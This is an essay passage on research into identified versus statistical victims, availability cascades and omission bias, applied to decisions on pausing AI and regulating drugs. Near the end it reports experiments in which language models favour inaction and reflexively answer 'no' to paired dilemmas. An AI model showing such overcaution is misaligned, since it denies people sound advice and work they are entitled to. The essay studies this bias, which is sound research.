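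The official and the donor also encounter the victim at different times. Donors in Small and colleagues' experiments learned about the girl before they gave, but Tommy from Saginaw becomes an identified victim only after the FDA has approved the drug that kills him. The agency's critics say that its staff fear blame, whereas the five-dollar experiments measured sympathy. Those experiments therefore never supported the critics' claim, and the failure to replicate them does not weaken it. Jenni and Loewenstein came closest to testing the claim with their third explanation, that blame is easier to assign after the event, and they found only weak support for it.

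Some evidence comes from doctors instead of donors. Kogut and Ritov describe a 1990 study in which Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors were more likely to order an extra test or recommend a risky therapy when considering one patient than when considering a group. A drug regulator always considers a group, so it may be warier of a risky treatment than the doctors who would prescribe it. However, the study compared single patients with groups, and none of the patients had to be named.

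### What a campaigner can expect from a number

Kazman and Olvera used their figures of 22,000 heart patients and 106,000 children to try to make people care about deaths that nobody had counted. The experiments are somewhat encouraging for such campaigners, since the public seems to respond to statistical victims. Donors who read only statistics still gave about a quarter of their $5 in the 2006 experiments, and in the large replication people offered as much to anonymous children as to named ones.

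But the size of the number may have little effect on readers. If people offer no more money to help eight children than to help one, they may not care much more about 106,000 than about 17,000, one of the lower estimates for Golden Rice. The difference does matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do. An exaggerated figure may persuade few extra readers and be easy for opponents to attack.

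People can respond more to the size of a number when they see another number beside it. Erlandsson cites an experiment in which people would donate no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100 when they saw only one of the figures, but almost twice as much for the 200 when they saw both. A campaigner who thinks that a delay caused more deaths than it prevented therefore has good reason to show both figures together.

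People also respond to proportions. Erlandsson found that when people see one project on its own, the share of victims saved is the easiest thing for them to judge. "Streptokinase prevents 18 per cent of deaths among heart attack patients in hospital" may move people more than the number of lives saved. This can mislead people, because a campaigner can make a small programme look impressive by choosing a small enough group. A treatment that saves six patients out of six saves the same number of people as one that saves six out of a hundred.

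Individual victims of delay are hard to identify. Of every hundred heart attack patients who died without streptokinase, about 18 would have lived with it, but nobody knows which ones, so a photograph of one of the hundred would most likely show someone who would have died anyway. Showing donors a particular victim also may not increase donations. In Majumder and colleagues' experiment, Americans offered less to children with Russian names than to children they knew nothing about. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is more than the average benefit of identification in Lee and Feeley's data. A charity that shows American donors the Indian children who might have eaten Golden Rice could have the same problem.

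Telling people that they care more about the girl than about the famine also looks unpromising. In Small and colleagues' first experiment, people who were taught about this effect gave less to the girl and no more to anyone else. Maier and colleagues repeated the lesson in their replication and found no support for that result. All of these studies measured real or hypothetical gifts to the sick and the poor. None of them tested whether people would support a faster drug approval, or a longer pause in AI development, after hearing how many people it would save.

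## Whether catastrophe victims are easier to see than victims of delay

People who think AI policy is too cautious usually assume that the victims of a disaster are vivid and the victims of a delay are not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this complaint more generally in *Precautions against What?* (2005). He argued that any precaution creates risks of its own, so nobody can be cautious about everything. When a rule of caution seems clear, the reason is often that one risk comes to mind more easily than the others, whatever its size. The Philippine ruling against Golden Rice fits his description, since the judges worried about an uncertain harm to the environment and took the harm from vitamin A deficiency for granted.

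Critics reply that the victims of an AI catastrophe are hard to picture too. Nobody has died in one, and if precaution works, nobody will find out whom it saved.

### Deaths that never happen

Suppose a government delays an AI system that would have killed everyone, and researchers use the time to fix it. None of the eight billion people alive knows that the delay saved them. Those who lost money or a relative in the meantime may well think the delay was pointless. Something similar happened with the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers spent years correcting dates in old software, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was never serious.

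Frances Kelsey received a medal for keeping thalidomide off the US market, but only because birth defects in other countries had shown the harm it could do. If a catastrophe that would have killed people everywhere were prevented, no other country would have suffered it and shown the harm.

The FDA's critics say that officials are too cautious because they fear blame for approving a harmful drug. If an AI system helped somebody make a virus that killed a million people, the families, reporters and legislators would be at least as angry as they were over any drug. But nobody would be left to blame an official who permitted a system that killed everybody, whereas an official who delayed a harmless system would soon hear complaints from its makers. Fear of blame therefore favours approval when the possible outcome is that everybody dies.

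Companies have a similar incentive. A firm with assets of $10 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so a disaster costing $1 trillion threatens its owners no more than one costing $10 billion. Lipsitch and colleagues, who argued that society underprotects people against unpredictable disasters, suggest regulation or compulsory liability insurance to correct this. They also point out that such deaths can become predictable when many risks are added up across a society. If a thousand factories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding in a given year, about one will explode each year, and an insurer can plan for it. Neither insurance nor adding up risks works well for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the insurance and there is only one humanity.

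### Comparing the two groups

Victims can go unseen because nobody knows who they are, nobody connects their deaths with a decision, or the harm doesn't come to mind.

| | Victims of a delay | Victims of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Does anybody know who they are? | Some are already ill, but nobody knows which of them faster AI would save. Most will fall ill later. | If it would kill only some people, nobody knows which. If it would kill everyone, each person knows that he or she is included. |
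| Can anybody connect the deaths with the decision? | Seldom. Researchers can estimate how many people died but not which. | Survivors probably could, if there were any. If precaution prevents the catastrophe, there are no deaths to connect. |
| Does the harm come to mind? | The diseases do, but the delay rarely does. | It depends on films, warnings and recent accidents. |

Both groups are mostly statistical before the decision, but each has an awkward case.

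Victims of delay who are already dying are hard to classify as identified or statistical. The philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), counts a victim as identified even if we don't know her name, as with a person lying injured in a particular wrecked car on a particular corner. By that standard, every patient on a cancer ward is an identified victim of cancer, even though no one will trace her death to a delay in AI. Ritov and Garcia (2022) report that people are more reluctant to take a ventilator away from a patient and give it to someone else once they know the patient's name, and warn that this reluctance can lead to more deaths overall.

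Because new drugs take years to test, a pause in AI training would mostly harm people who will need treatment in the 2040s, most of whom are healthy today. A patient dying now would probably die even without a pause, unless trials became much faster. But a rule that keeps an existing AI tool out of her hospital could harm her, and a campaigner against that rule could fairly use her photograph.

Everyone can name a victim of extinction, beginning with themselves. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, but in fact either nobody would die or all eight billion people would. People are therefore uncertain only about whether it will happen, and not about who would die, as they are with ordinary statistical deaths. They can want to prevent it without feeling sympathy for strangers, because they would die too.

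An extinction also kills the whole group at risk, which might make people take it more seriously. The Australian Psychological Society describes a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people were more willing to send aid that would save 1,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. The aid would save 14 per cent of the smaller camp and 0.6 per cent of the larger one. The second figure is close to the share of humanity that dies in a year. If proportions have the same effect on views of AI policy, people would give more weight to the victims of a catastrophe than to the victims of delay. However, the aid in the study was certain to save people, while a year of safety research might lower the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, which is much harder to feel anything about.

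### Evidence that people overreact to disasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate dozens of hazards. How strongly they wanted the government to reduce a risk depended mostly on a group of qualities he called dread. People dread a hazard if it seems uncontrollable and deadly and could kill many people at once. Members of the public ranked nuclear power at or near the top, while experts, who went mostly by yearly deaths, ranked it far lower. An AI system that could kill everyone has all of these qualities, so people who are asked about it should want a lot of protection. Slovic's method can't measure how often they would think of it without being asked.

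In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe how a danger comes to preoccupy a whole country. An availability cascade, as they call it, usually begins with a striking event. People who know little about the danger go by what others seem to believe, and people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily examples come to mind, and the likelier it seems. Andreessen, who called blocking life-saving AI a form of murder, wrote in *Availability Cascades*, a post on his site, that the concept is the most important idea he has come across in twenty years.

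Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. It covered the waste with earth and sold the land to the school board for a dollar, and a school and houses were soon built there. The canal overflowed in 1976. Local newspapers printed alarming stories, and Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised the residents. They once decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol. "It was a way of keeping us in the news," she wrote. The state moved 239 families in 1978, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more, the day after residents had held two federal officials hostage. Congress then passed a law to clean up waste sites across the country, and had allocated $13.6 billion for this by 1994.

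Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. Follow-up studies by the state health department had found no abnormal trends in the residents' health, and a federal study of 6,000 samples had found no contamination. Yet by 1987 Americans ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems, ahead of pesticides and indoor air pollution.

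The case is persuasive about how fear spreads, although a study of a few hundred families could miss a modest rise in cancer. It is weaker evidence that such fear is usually excessive, because Kuran and Sunstein chose three scares they already considered overblown, much as Kazman chose drugs that worked. They grant that these campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor", and their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. A cascade can also form around the victims of a regulation. Kuran and Sunstein note that some companies try to start cascades by publicising enormous damages awards to win support for changing the law.

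Strong feelings can also make people ignore probabilities. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee that asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid a $20 penalty, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1 per cent and $18 if it was 99 per cent. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Paying $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock works out at $700 per shock avoided, about seventy times the rate at 99 per cent.

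Zeckhauser and Sunstein think this happened with nuclear power. An official commission expected the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania to cause less than one case of cancer. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted nuclear disaster, came out the same month. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say the accident stopped the construction of new American reactors for thirty years, and that the coal and oil plants built instead surely harmed many more people through air pollution. If they are right, fear of a disaster caused a delay that did great harm. Fear was probably not the only cause, because American orders for reactors had fallen sharply before the accident as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

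Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention in a footnote that people who ignore probabilities can also do too little. Someone who reacts the same way to a 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe will overreact if the lower figure is right and underreact if the higher one is. Nobody can tell which mistake people are making without an estimate of the risk.

### Evidence that people neglect disasters

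The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that the rarest and worst disasters get too little attention. He gives three reasons: people have no examples to call to mind, they go numb at mass death, and the law does too little to deter those who create the risk. The public usually worries more than experts do about familiar and striking dangers, but he says experts worry more about rare catastrophic ones. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh, who gives a similar explanation, that people judge danger by emotional memory and nobody has any memory of human extinction.

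Slovic, who also studied dread, tries to explain in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) why people ignore genocide. In 1994 the United Nations cut its force in Rwanda from 2,500 to 270 during a genocide that killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. The evening news on the American network CBS spent three minutes on the mass murder in Darfur, Sudan, in all of 2004. Slovic thinks that our feelings evolved to deal with dangers to ourselves and a few people around us, and that they respond less and less to each additional death. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi on nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

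Numbness to large numbers dulls people's feeling for the victims of delay too, but it dulls their feeling for the larger group more. Suppose feeling grew with the logarithm of the number of deaths, as one nineteenth-century theory of perception would imply. Extinction would kill eight billion people, and a two-year delay of an AI that could prevent every death would cost about 120 million lives. The first number is 67 times the second but would feel only about 23 per cent worse.

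Slovic says his account needs more testing, and failed replications of studies with identified victims have weakened part of the research behind it. The finding that matters here, that people are indifferent to whether they are helping one child or eight, has held up better. A more serious difficulty is that the people who ignored Rwanda were not in danger themselves. People who are numb to the deaths of distant foreigners may still respond to a danger that includes them.

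*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the experiments closest to the question, in which people judged how bad human extinction would be. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all who ranked them in that order from best to worst then said which step was worse, from none to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone. The researchers gave different versions of the story to 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The table shows how many thought the step to extinction was worse.

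| What participants considered | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe that kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe that leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| A catastrophe that kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| A catastrophe that kills people who would otherwise have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

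Among 28 people who had made preventing extinction their main cause, 86 per cent said without any prompting that the last step was worse. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the people who die in the catastrophe and forget the long term. They suggest this could partly explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction.

Their results don't show that people neglect the victims of a catastrophe. Anyone who counts only people now alive should say that the first step is worse, because it kills four times as many as the second. The participants took account of the dead, but most overlooked the loss of future generations, which matters on the impersonal view, until the researchers mentioned it.

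In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely human extinction is and how much priority society should give to reducing the risk. The median American put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put the chance this century at 15 per cent. Of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

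This ranking is more reasonable than it may look. The median estimate implies 17 million expected deaths from extinction among today's 340 million Americans, or 170,000 a year over a century. That is more than four times the number who die on the roads each year, but a small fraction of the three million who die from all causes. Someone who took those numbers seriously and ignored future generations would rank extinction above car crashes and below healthcare. Its place below homelessness is harder to explain, unless people were thinking about more than deaths.

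In two further experiments, Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities. They asked some of 1,000 participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for it to become the top priority, and then asked them the same about humanity. This lowered the median probability at which participants said extinction should come first from 20 per cent to 9.5, but they still gave it no higher priority over other issues. Other participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, against 12 per cent among people who had no lesson.

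These surveys asked about extinction from any cause, and many people find probabilities difficult. In an earlier study by others, only about 3 per cent of participants expected extinction within a century. Still, people say extinction is bad and fairly likely, call it the top priority when it is the only issue mentioned, and rank it lower when they see the alternatives. If policymakers behave the same way, precaution will look most urgent in a debate about the catastrophe alone, roughly as Sunstein's complaint implies.

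### Before and after the first accident

Whether something similar has happened recently explains much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that people take too many precautions when examples come easily to mind and too few when none do. The authorities reacted strongly to Love Canal, Three Mile Island and the dragged pedestrian in San Francisco after those events had happened, whereas Wiener's argument concerns disasters that have not happened.

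An AI catastrophe is of the second kind, and extinction can never be of the first, because nobody would be left to remember it. People can still imagine an AI catastrophe. Films about murderous machines are older than the AI industry, and *The China Syndrome* seems to have helped people picture a nuclear disaster. But a film can also make a danger look like fiction, and none of the experiments described here tested which effect is stronger.

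A smaller AI accident could change public opinion quickly, and people may demand protection against a repeat of it even when a different accident would be worse. After thalidomide injured babies, Congress required companies to prove that drugs worked. Similarly, if an AI system breaks into companies' computers, the result may be rules on computer security but none on AI that helps to design a virus. The rules may also last much longer than the fear justifies, as the spending on waste sites did.

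Wiener thinks the best reason for precaution against some disasters is that nobody could learn from them, and he considers this a better reason than uncertainty. He also wants careful analysis of each precaution, since one that reduces a catastrophic risk may increase another. A pause that moved AI development to less careful countries would be an example.

### Whether identified people have a stronger claim

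Even if people do favour identified victims, they might be right to. On 5 August 2010 a mine in Chile collapsed with 33 men inside, and the government spent between $10 million and $20 million rescuing them, roughly $300,000 to $600,000 each. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, collects discussions of such cases by philosophers and social scientists. The book's publisher finds the rescue puzzling because the mining companies and the government had earlier passed over safety measures that would have saved lives more cheaply. The preference for identified victims also leads health systems to put treatment before prevention.

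The best defence of the rescue compares how much each person stands to lose. Suppose a company with 1,000 miners can either rescue one trapped man or buy equipment that will prevent two deaths next year. The trapped man will certainly die without help, while each of the others faces an extra one-in-500 risk of dying without the equipment. If we must justify our choice to each person separately, without adding small complaints together, the trapped man has by far the strongest complaint. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging risky policies by what each person could expect beforehand in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015).

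But the miners are the same people in both cases. If one man is trapped each year, the rescues lower each miner's yearly risk of death by one in 1,000, and the equipment lowers it by two in 1,000. All of them would choose the equipment if they had to decide before anybody was trapped. A defender of the rescue can say that abandoning a man within reach destroys the loyalty that makes dangerous work bearable. That harm is real and may sometimes justify the rescue, but it is one more harm to weigh against the others, and it doesn't show that one man's life is worth more because we know where he is.

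The philosopher Caspar Hare also distinguishes cases where there is a fact about who would have lived, even if nobody knows it, from cases where there may be no such fact. About 18 of every hundred heart patients who died without streptokinase probably belong to the first group. But if AI had arrived two years earlier, different researchers would have met, different trials would have started, and different people would have fallen ill, so perhaps nobody could truthfully say in 2042 that she would have been cured. If we owe less to people like her, the victims of an AI delay have a weaker claim than almost anyone else. In an extinction, by contrast, every person alive could truthfully say that they would have lived longer without it. This difference seems a poor reason to discount the victims of delay, since just as many people die whether or not there is a fact about who would have lived.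 For the same reason, Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical ground for treating unpredictable deaths differently from predictable ones.

The distinction between concentrated and thinly spread risk doesn't settle the argument about AI either. A 10 per cent chance that a launch kills everyone is a large risk for each of the eight billion people who bear it. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose risk of dying is about 0.07 per cent a year, would need about 150 years at that rate to face as much danger. Suppose that a gravely ill man has a 30 per cent chance of being cured if the launch goes ahead and none if it waits. If we may not add up different people's complaints, his outweighs each of the others, and the launch should go ahead however many billions of people it endangers. Few people would accept that. If we do add them up, we are back to comparing expected deaths, where it makes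 no difference whether anyone can name the victims.

### What is left of the salience argument

The claim that catastrophe victims are easier to see may well be right about particular decisions. If visibility drives AI policy, we would expect governments to act after accidents that make the news, ignore equally serious warnings that come without an accident, and write rules against the last accident. We can check this against the record of AI laws. The claim is most plausible for accidents that leave survivors, because regulators expect to be blamed for those.

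The claim that catastrophe victims are easier to see fails as a general argument against precaution. Before a catastrophe, nobody can identify its victims, just as nobody can yet identify the patients of the 2040s. If precaution succeeds, the people it saved are even harder to count than the victims of delay, since a researcher can at least estimate how many people a late drug would have saved. A fear that spread through a cascade can still be justified. Love Canal may have been a false alarm, but people also learned the truth about smoking through a campaign.

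The models that favour delay also don't depend on anyone picturing a disaster. Somebody who has never seen a film about AI could put a 10 per cent risk into the break-even formula and conclude that a delay was worthwhile. That estimate might be far too high, and salience might be the reason, but showing this would require an argument for a lower figure.

Sunstein's point holds against defenders of delay who skip this calculation. A pause also has victims, and calling it the cautious option doesn't mean it kills fewer people.

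## Experiments on omission bias in approval and delay decisions

A pause may look cautious partly because it looks like doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Critics of slow drug approval think regulators show this bias. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries far too much about approving bad drugs compared with failing to approve good ones, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

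Most of the experiments are about vaccination, where a parent or a government has to create a small risk to remove a larger one.

### Ten deaths in ten thousand

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) paid 53 undergraduates to answer questions about an imaginary disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine costing $2 a child protects everyone from the disease, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. A table listed possible death rates from the vaccine, from 0 to 9 in 10,000, with the net fall in deaths and the cost of each life saved. The students stated the highest rate the government should tolerate if it made the vaccine compulsory.

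Anyone who only wanted to minimise children's deaths would answer 9, because the programme would still save one child in 10,000. Only 9 per cent of the students gave an answer that high, and 57 per cent chose a number between 1 and 8. Another 23 per cent would accept no deaths from the vaccine, and so would let the disease kill ten children to keep the vaccine from killing one. The rest gave no usable answer.

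The students might have had other reasons. Some could have thought the vaccine too expensive, since each life saved costs $20,000 at the highest death rate, but nearly everyone gave the same answer when Ritov and Baron raised its price to $10. Some students also objected to compulsion. One wrote that "you can't force parents" to give a child something that could kill it. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron therefore asked 28 students whether they would support a law and whether they would vaccinate a one-year-old of their own. The average limits were 5.8 deaths in 10,000 for the law and 5.5 for their own child, so a dislike of compulsion can't explain much.

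In a pilot study, many of the reasons students gave were about responsibility. One student explained that if the child died from the vaccine, "It would have been my fault".

### When the same children would die either way

Ritov and Baron then asked the 53 students to suppose that any child the vaccine killed would have died of the disease anyway. The number of deaths was the same as before at every point in the table, but 47 per cent of the students accepted the maximum, up from 9 per cent. Two-thirds raised their limit, and 4 per cent lowered it.

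*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) suggests that people count deaths from the vaccine and deaths from the disease separately. A rise in one count weighs more than an equal fall in the other, just as people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning it. If the children killed by the vaccine would have died from the disease anyway, there is only one count, and vaccination lowers it. Baron and Ritov admit that this can't explain the students who tolerated no vaccine deaths at all, unless those students gave no weight to the lives saved.

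The same objection came up in real policy in the early 1970s, when American researchers considered seeding hurricanes with chemicals to weaken them. Opponents argued that even if seeding reduced the total damage, the storm would hit different people, and the government would be responsible for what happened to them.

Delaying AI and launching it too early would also kill mostly different people. Suppose an early launch would kill everybody and a year's wait would prevent this. About 0.75 per cent of the victims would have died during that year anyway. The rest are like children killed by a vaccine who would have been fine without it. Similarly, most of the patients who die during a wait would not have died from an early launch, because in most cases it would not have caused a catastrophe. People who think like the students will be uncomfortable with both choices, and probably most uncomfortable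 with whichever one they see as an action.

Ritov and Baron think this discomfort is a mistake. Suppose you can either kill five people or let ten die, and the victims will be chosen at random from the same population either way. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so they would all want you to act. This is a good argument for the vaccine, since as far as anybody knows each child faces the same odds.

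The argument that everybody would prefer the choice with fewer expected deaths applies less well to AI, because people's odds differ. Suppose that AI would prevent every death, and that launching it now instead of next year adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. An 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would gain from the early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance is less than one in a thousand, would lose. A government could still choose the option with fewer expected deaths, but it couldn't claim that everybody would prefer it.

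### Uncertainty about what an act will do

Ritov and Baron's second experiment included several variations on the vaccine. In one, 100 of every 10,000 children are susceptible to its side effects, and no test can show which. The students knew that the overall risk stayed the same, but their average limit for their own child fell from 5.5 deaths in 10,000 to 4.4. When Ritov and Baron added that a chemical in the body made these children susceptible, the limit fell to 3.2.

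Hearing about a group susceptible to the disease had no such effect. In a third experiment, with 30 students, 18 were less willing to vaccinate when they knew of a group at risk from the vaccine, and three were more willing. When they knew of a group at risk from the disease, the changes roughly cancelled out. The students treated missing information as a reason not to act only when it concerned the consequences of acting.

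An official deciding on an AI system will also lack information about whether the system is dangerous and how many patients a delay would harm. If officials think as the students did, those asked to approve the system will mostly worry about the danger, and those asked to order a pause will mostly worry about the patients.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the FDA strongly dislikes risks it can't measure precisely, and that it should favor them instead. They have a point about drugs, because doctors can learn a lot from the first patients to take a poorly understood drug, but their argument doesn't apply to a product that nobody could withdraw.

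### Accountable people judging a drug

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied a decision closer to a regulator's. They asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, and varied its expected risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their answers.

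People were more willing to accept a drug if it was safer and more beneficial. They were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. Accountable people judging a new drug with a moderate or high risk were also more likely to put off the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. They thought about the problem in more complex ways than the others did, so they don't seem to have been careless.

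Tetlock and Boettger think people resist any change that would harm an identifiable group because they weigh losses more heavily than gains and want to avoid blame, and that these two causes reinforce each other. This is much closer to what the FDA's critics claim than the experiments on charitable giving were. The participants had no careers at stake, whereas a drug reviewer might have to face a congressional committee, so the effect could be stronger in a real agency. But reviewers also judge drugs every day, and may be better than the participants at weighing lives saved against lives lost.

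An earlier study, *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), found that accountability can reduce some errors of judgement and worsen others. Making officials explain themselves might help if they had to account for the patients who waited as well as those who were poisoned.

Tetlock and Boettger hesitate to call their result a bias, since a choice that looks irrational within one ethical or political framework can look reasonable within another. For example, a person who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would treat a new drug with special caution and would not consider this an error. But that belief doesn't explain why the same person would pass the decision to someone else.

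### Parents who refused a vaccine

Tetlock and Boettger's participants judged an imaginary drug. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) looked for omission bias in parents' actual decisions about the whooping cough vaccine. They sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 replied. Of these, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would.

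The refusers were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. That belief may have been false, but it isn't omission bias. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers accounted for their beliefs about the danger. Chance alone would produce a link this strong about four times in a thousand. But the magazine's readers were not typical parents, since about four in ten of those who replied were refusers. Parents who had already refused a vaccine might also choose answers that justified their decision.

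*Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which DiBonaventura and Chapman asked adults to imagine a 10 per cent chance of catching a disease, and a vaccine that might cause the same disease. Many refused the vaccine even when its risk was 9 per cent or less. They can't have been avoiding a worse illness, because the imaginary vaccine could cause only the disease it prevented. People who showed more omission bias were also less likely to get a real flu vaccine when it was free.

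Distrust may also be part of the explanation. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias had less trust in medical providers. A parent who doubts what doctors say about side effects has reason to set a low limit, and a questionnaire may measure that doubt as bias.

### Whether there is an omission or a bias

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, doubted that people were generally reluctant to vaccinate. They surveyed 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, whereas someone with omission bias would have refused. They also showed that the measures used in earlier studies could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not.

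Ritov and Baron's own results support this complaint. In their second experiment, students would tolerate a vaccine about half as deadly as the disease. In their fourth, 40 students said how many children in 100,000 the flu would have to kill before they would use a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000. The average answer was 2,584, or more than 250 times as many. For a vaccine that kills 1,000 in 100,000, the average was 10,693, or about 11 times as many. A few very high answers probably pulled up the averages. But if the ratio can be 2 or 250 depending on the question, the experiments don't measure how much worse people think it is to cause a death than to allow one.

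Connolly and Reb think that people try to avoid regret. Some participants expected to feel worse if a vaccine injured their child, and others if the disease did, and each group chose the option they expected to regret less. Few mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices. Ritov and Baron had already argued that using regret to justify inaction is a kind of selfishness, because the person who decides feels the regret while somebody else dies. This criticism seems fair when applied to an official but harsh on a parent, who will grieve for the child.

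Baron and Ritov (2004) replied to such criticism in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. They reported new data that showed omission bias with methods they considered appropriate. They conceded that some people have the opposite bias and prefer to act, and that omission bias seems to depend mostly on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts.

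They argue that omission bias matters even if only a substantial minority of people have it. That is true of vaccination, because a disease can keep spreading if enough parents refuse. In a government agency, it depends on whether the people with the bias can block a decision, as one FDA official did by holding up new heart drugs for years.

### A replication and a meta-analysis

In 1991 Spranca, Minsk and Baron published a story about John, a tennis player whose opponent in a final is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while his opponent chooses that dressing. Of 33 readers who compared the endings, ten thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet.

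Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this with 313 Americans, using the tennis story and another about a witness to a car accident. Each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare them and guess the purpose of the study. People who read about a harmful act rated it about 0.45 standard deviations more immoral than others rated the omission, and held the person more responsible. But they expected him to feel less regret, the opposite of what earlier research had found. They probably assumed that a man who tries to make his opponent ill would be less likely to be sorry.

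Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. On average, people judged acts more harshly than omissions by 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.77. This means that a person judging a harmful act would be harsher than another person judging an equally harmful omission about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The ends of the interval correspond to 54 and 71 per cent. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

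This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for the identified-victim effect. Feldman co-wrote both of these papers and the two failed replications of that effect, so he was not simply inclined to reject old results.

The effect in the meta-analysis was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame, so the average of 0.45 probably overstates how much the bias distorts regulators' own choices. But if the public blames people more for acts than for omissions, an official without the bias still has a reason to behave as though he had it.

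### Asking the same question in two ways

Some of the newest experiments on omission bias test language models, using a method that would also suit decisions about AI policy. The researchers describe a situation in which one outcome will follow unless somebody acts, then describe it again with the outcomes reversed. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose operation is either already scheduled or not. An adviser who recommends letting the scheduled operation go ahead, but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient when it is unscheduled, has no consistent opinion about the operation and only prefers inaction.

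Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 such pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended inaction both times in 6 per cent of the pairs, the lowest share, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 that they tested did so in 55 per cent, the highest. The average was about 30 per cent, but they had selected moral dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On the dilemmas they left out, the average was about 12 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended action both times more often than inaction both times, doing so in 23 per cent of the pairs. None of the eight is among the strongest models of 2026.

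In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models stayed biased in cases closer to everyday life, but the human participants did not show the bias. This is another sign that human omission bias depends heavily on the materials used.

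There seems to be no published experiment in which people decide whether to license or pause an AI system. An official who asked a biased model for advice could get the answer "no" to both "Should we approve this system?" and "Should we stop this system?"

### What counts as inaction in AI policy

Lee and colleagues define inaction as leaving alone whatever would otherwise happen. For the release of an AI system, that depends on the law. If the company needs a licence, the system stays unreleased until an official approves it, so refusing is the omission. If the company needs no permission, the system comes out unless an official stops it, so letting the release continue is the omission.

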